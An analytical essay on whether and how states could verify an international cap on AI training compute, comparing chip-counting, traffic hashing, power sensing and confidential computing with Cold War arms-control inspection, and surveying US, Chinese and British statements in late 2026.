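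The dates in the last column closely follow the draft's estimates of how fast each size of cluster could reach the limit. But they are early enough only for the smallest cluster in each group. A site with 9,000 H100s need not be registered until day 10, although on the draft's assumptions it could train a banned model in 31 hours. Appendix D also allows more time overall than the agreement it belongs to, which sets a single deadline of 120 days.

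Developers can also link small clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. 625 groups of 16 chips contain as many chips as a data centre of 10,000, though slow connections between the groups would waste much of their capacity. The draft forbids people to link small clusters for this purpose or to move them to avoid monitoring, but it asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody is collecting chips.

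Baker and colleagues chose a much larger scale, thousands of AI chips running for several months. They had different rules in mind, such as requiring developers to test a leading model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. An agreement like that can ignore small projects. On the assumptions used above, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, sixteen times the draft's limit. Inspectors who could reliably detect only projects of that size might miss 1,000 chips running for a month, which would be enough to violate the draft.

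They would gain a much shorter list of places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for 10,000 H100s. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Most of these buildings probably contain few AI chips or none, but inspectors would have to check. The draft's threshold is lower still, at 16 H100s. These use about 11 kilowatts before cooling, as much as a home charger for an electric car, so they could be in almost any office or university laboratory.

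Under the draft, a university with 24 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden and suggest that governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity. The authorities would still have to search for such clusters among people who had no intention of building a superintelligence. If the agreement covered only clusters of thousands of chips, inspectors would have no reason to contact the university.

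Negotiators could make verification easier by permitting larger training runs. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would set the absolute limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft's limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach that, and 100,000 would take nine and a half months. Inspectors would then mainly look for sites that satellites can see. But states could also legally train much more powerful models. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much computing it takes to make a model dangerous.

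Better algorithms would weaken either limit. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a job that needs 10,000 H100s would need about 1,100 two years later. A site that small would have no cooling towers and would look much like the back of a hotel. Scher and colleagues accept that even with the draft's restrictions on research, their threshold may have to come down, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, which fit in a single server.

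## Whether states would accept inspection of the computing power they keep

A threshold of eight or sixteen chips would bring foreign inspectors into many buildings, including some that belong to armies and intelligence services. Zorin said in 1961 that inspecting retained forces would be disguised espionage. A government made to open its data centres could make the same complaint, and it would have more to fear from theft than the Soviet Union did.

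### What an inspector could carry away

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection could transmit it in about 13 minutes. By contrast, American inspectors at Votkinsk could measure an SS-25 missile but could not take one away with them. Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement, also points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, so a thief would get most of the benefit without the investment.

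Training methods are valuable too. A rival that learned them could get more out of its own chips, including any it had hidden, so a leak would both harm the company and weaken the agreement.

Military data centres are the hardest case. Even a log that omits what the chips are computing shows when they are busy, and a sudden rise in activity might reveal an operation. Barnett expects some states to refuse to let anyone track the chips at these sites. But if an agreement exempts military sites, a state can do its banned training there. Even a state with no AI chips on its bases could prove this only by letting someone inspect them.

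Inspection would also produce a list of targets for an attacker. The draft agreement would move every cluster above the threshold into declared facilities, which would make inspection easier but leave fewer sites to attack. Destroying ten sites would eliminate 5 per cent of a state's compute if its chips were spread evenly over 200 sites, but half if they were spread evenly over 20.

The monitoring equipment is another worry, because a device that can stop banned training might also be able to stop every other use of the computing power. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Even with that safeguard, a state whose banks and army relied on AI would be letting its rival help design equipment that might be able to shut that AI down.

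The state would run all these risks before it knew whether the other side's declaration was complete. If the agreement collapsed a month later, the state could start training again, but it could not get its weights back. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their own draft.

The argument about targets is weaker than it was in 1961. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, and a nuclear power could still retaliate after losing all of them, whereas the Soviet Union might not have been able to retaliate after losing its launch pads. The argument about theft is stronger, and most replies to the objection try to address it.

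### Counting the chips and leaving the work alone

The simplest reply is that a state could declare who owns its chips and where they are without declaring what they are used for. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and put cameras on the exits to make sure none were removed. They could be escorted while counting and would not need to use the computers. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately, given access to the buildings. Location signals from the chips would reveal even less, since they might show only the general area, but the chips would need better security first.

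Inspectors can verify a limit on the number of chips by counting them, but to verify a limit on training, they have to learn something about how the chips are used.

Barnett mentions a crude solution for states that trust no monitoring device. They can switch off or disconnect their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. This works today and reveals almost nothing to the rival. But the chips can then do no useful work, so this amounts to destroying them, except that the owner can reverse it.

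### Agreed measurements

Inspectors could instead take only a few physical measurements that both sides had agreed on beforehand. The most promising may be the amount of data that moves between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, while chips used to answer questions send out only text.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. If the slow link carried one megabyte a second, it could send about 250,000 words or pieces of words each second, at four bytes each. But one full update to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send, and training needs thousands of updates. Developers can compress updates and send them less often, so the limit would need a wide margin. Scher and Thiergart think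 minor changes to existing equipment would be enough, and inspectors would need to enter the building but not see any code.

The limit stops groups from working together, but a single group could still train on its own. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months. An agreement using this method would need smaller groups or another check on long jobs.

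Electricity use is another possible measurement. Training and answering questions load the chips differently, but an operator who knows what the sensors record can try to make one look like the other. Scher and Thiergart think that telling them apart by power use is likely to be difficult against a determined state, and easier if the state briefly lets inspectors see the code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this problem using the current the chips draw, and cites a set of recordings from Nvidia H200s in which some of the training is hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

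### Checking data without reading it

Other methods would let inspectors test the work itself while keeping its content secret. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre as hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

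1. Taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world compute hashes of all the traffic.
2. Some time later, an auditor picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them.
3. The owner sends the data to a sealed facility, which confirms that it matches the hashes and checks it against the rules.
4. The auditor learns whether the data passed, but does not see it.

A state that secretly trained a model would have to move it out to use it elsewhere, and the taps would record the transfer. The state commits itself before it knows what the other side will choose to examine, as with the zones of 1962 and the warhead counts under New START.

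An auditor who checks a small random sample of the traffic will probably detect a large forbidden transfer. Suppose the taps divide the traffic into blocks of one gigabyte and the auditor examines 1 per cent of them at random. A one-terabyte model fills 1,000 blocks, so the chance that the auditor picks at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. For a ten-gigabyte file, the chance is less than 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the sealed facility recognises any forbidden data it receives.

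The owner could also smuggle information out in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their address labels, and hashes would not detect it. Cankaya and colleagues add a gateway device to remove such signals. Their design does not need a processor that both sides trust, which matters because each side would suspect a chip supplied by the other. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so by their estimate money is not the obstacle.

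Compute accounting involves rerunning jobs from an operator's log. This would require the owner to hand over its model and data, so the reruns have to take place on a small cluster that both sides have secured. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks still to be done, and Scher and Thiergart say it would be difficult.

The last approach relies on confidential computing, a security feature of the AI chip. It runs a program in a sealed part of the chip, which the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and produces a signed statement of what ran. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia offers this on the H100, but it is better suited to checking a single chip than to proving what happened in a full training run. Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will support several chips at once. China would still have to trust security features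 designed by an American company, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with this approach.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips, with cameras at the exits | Number, type and address | Usable now |
| Switching chips off | That the chips are idle | Usable now, but ends their useful work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff tell them | Usable now, with uncertain results |
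| Limits on data links | How the chips connect | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Power and current sensors | How hard the chips are working | Needs research |
| Hashes of network traffic | Whether sampled data passed | A design, with the demonstration device still to build |
| Rerunning logged jobs | Whether the results match | Needs a cluster both sides trust |
| Confidential computing | Which program ran | Suited to single chips |

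The methods that work today either reveal little about how computing power is used or depend on people. Most methods that could check use while protecting secrets need more work, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until that work is done.

### Opening up in stages

Appendix C of the draft agreement sets out a staged version that starts with confidence building and transparency and works up to the full agreement. Scher and colleagues say that arms control agreements have historically developed this way, and that governments could begin before they were willing to accept the later stages. Two governments might, for instance, exchange totals for their largest commercial data centres, then let inspectors count the chips in a few of them, and leave monitoring how the chips are used until later. A state that disliked what happened at one stage could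 stop there, having revealed fairly little.

The draft relies on inspectors inside the data centres until secure monitoring devices are ready, so the most intrusive inspection would come at the start of the full agreement, when the governments trusted each other least. They could wait for the devices, but chips would keep spreading in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues fear that states that do not yet have large secret AI facilities may build them.

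Barnett argues that a state that refuses inspection can later change its mind, but better algorithms are almost impossible to take back. This is a reason to start early with whatever inspection states will tolerate, even if it is only a count.

States might also accept more inspection if they got something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. A country such as China would then have a reason to admit inspectors even if it did not trust Washington, and it would get the chips straight away.

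### How chips differ from missiles

Khrushchev promised to let inspectors go anywhere in the Soviet Union once disarmament was complete, because by then there would be nothing to hide. Under the draft agreement, the owners of AI chips keep using them to serve customers, perhaps for decades, and will have trade secrets for as long as they compete. Postponing inspection until the secrets are gone would mean never inspecting, so a way of protecting secrets is much more important to a chip agreement than it was to the plans of 1961.

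Civilian use also has advantages for inspection. Unlike missile bases, many data centres rent their chips to outsiders, and their operators already have to keep each customer's work hidden from the others. Inspectors could start at these data centres, where secrecy matters less to national defence.

Checking how chips are used also allows a bargain that the negotiators of 1961 did not have, in which a state could keep all its chips but accept a limit on what it does with them. In 1961, an extra missile was itself a violation, and a state had no comparable way to keep it and show every day that it was being used for something harmless. Such checks would, however, expose what owners most want to keep private, which is how they use their chips.

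Both powers made their missiles at home, so counting new ones meant sending inspectors into each other's arms plants. AI chips, by contrast, come from a few firms, and Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold. Governments could therefore start by tracking chips from the factories, without inspecting data centres. This would get harder if production spread to more firms.

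Better algorithms work against the inspectors. Twenty missiles in a tunnel are still twenty missiles three years later, but the same hidden chips can train a more capable model every year. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability that range from threefold, the rate Scher and colleagues use, to 60-fold. The size of cluster that inspectors have to watch would need to fall as fast. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents:

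| Time since the agreement | If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 5.3 | 0.27 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 0.004 |
| 3 years | 0.6 | Less than 0.0001 |

Even at the slow rate, inspectors would be looking for single chips within three years. A government that signed such an agreement could not know how much inspection it was accepting. Inspectors would also have to verify the draft's restrictions on research, and Barnett warns that states that keep inspectors out of their military data centres may also keep them out of their secret research programmes.

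Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove it had deleted every copy of an AI model, whereas inspectors can watch a crew crush a missile. If a dangerous model already existed, limits on training would come too late, and inspectors would have to monitor any cluster large enough to run it.

### Doubts about limiting compute

Some researchers doubt that arms control methods suit AI at all. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no similar measurements that could detect harmful outcomes before they happen, and studying a model's internal workings does not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. This is a strong objection to a treaty that promises safe models, but it matters less for a limit on chips, because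 inspectors can count chips and measure their power.

A limit that inspectors can verify may still be the wrong limit. Baker and colleagues say that even if inspectors could perfectly verify that a model was trained with fewer than a set number of operations, they would not know whether the rule reduces the danger. For example, developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, which a cap on training does not limit. Barnett thinks that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if algorithms improved so much that one consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

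Whether the intrusion is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable, so they accept costs to industry, the loss of useful AI and some added risk of authoritarian rule. A government that put the chance at one in 100,000 would have little reason to let foreigners inspect its military computers. Baker and colleagues have less drastic rules in mind but still warn that careless verification could hold back innovation and concentrate power, so they would exempt small-scale computing. Barnett accepts that monitoring all large training runs is less useful to governments content with lower assurance, such as those that would rely on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

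The United States may also be able to get some of the same protection without an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, domestic regulation alone could cover the most advanced AI, at least for a while. The United States would avoid inspection, but other countries would have no assurance about what it was doing.

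### What governments said in late 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a brief report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, both of which the White House also announced. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had also announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

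The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Arthur Dean's rule that the obligation determines the type of control applies here too, because counting chips cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

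None of these accounts mentions inspection or a mutual limit on chips. Chips came up in Bessent's interview, but as goods the United States restricts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him on the Nvidia H200, still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. That week the Commerce Department had tightened the rules further, including for chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These American rules restrict what China may obtain and do not limit the chips the United States keeps.

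On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed something broader, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

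The guardrail about independent experts comes closest to inspection. These experts would check how developers manage risk, but the statement does not specify who would appoint them or whether they could enter a data centre. It also does not mention inspecting compute or limiting chips.

No government in these statements says whether it would accept inspection of the chips it keeps, so none has taken McCloy's position or Zorin's. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again there.
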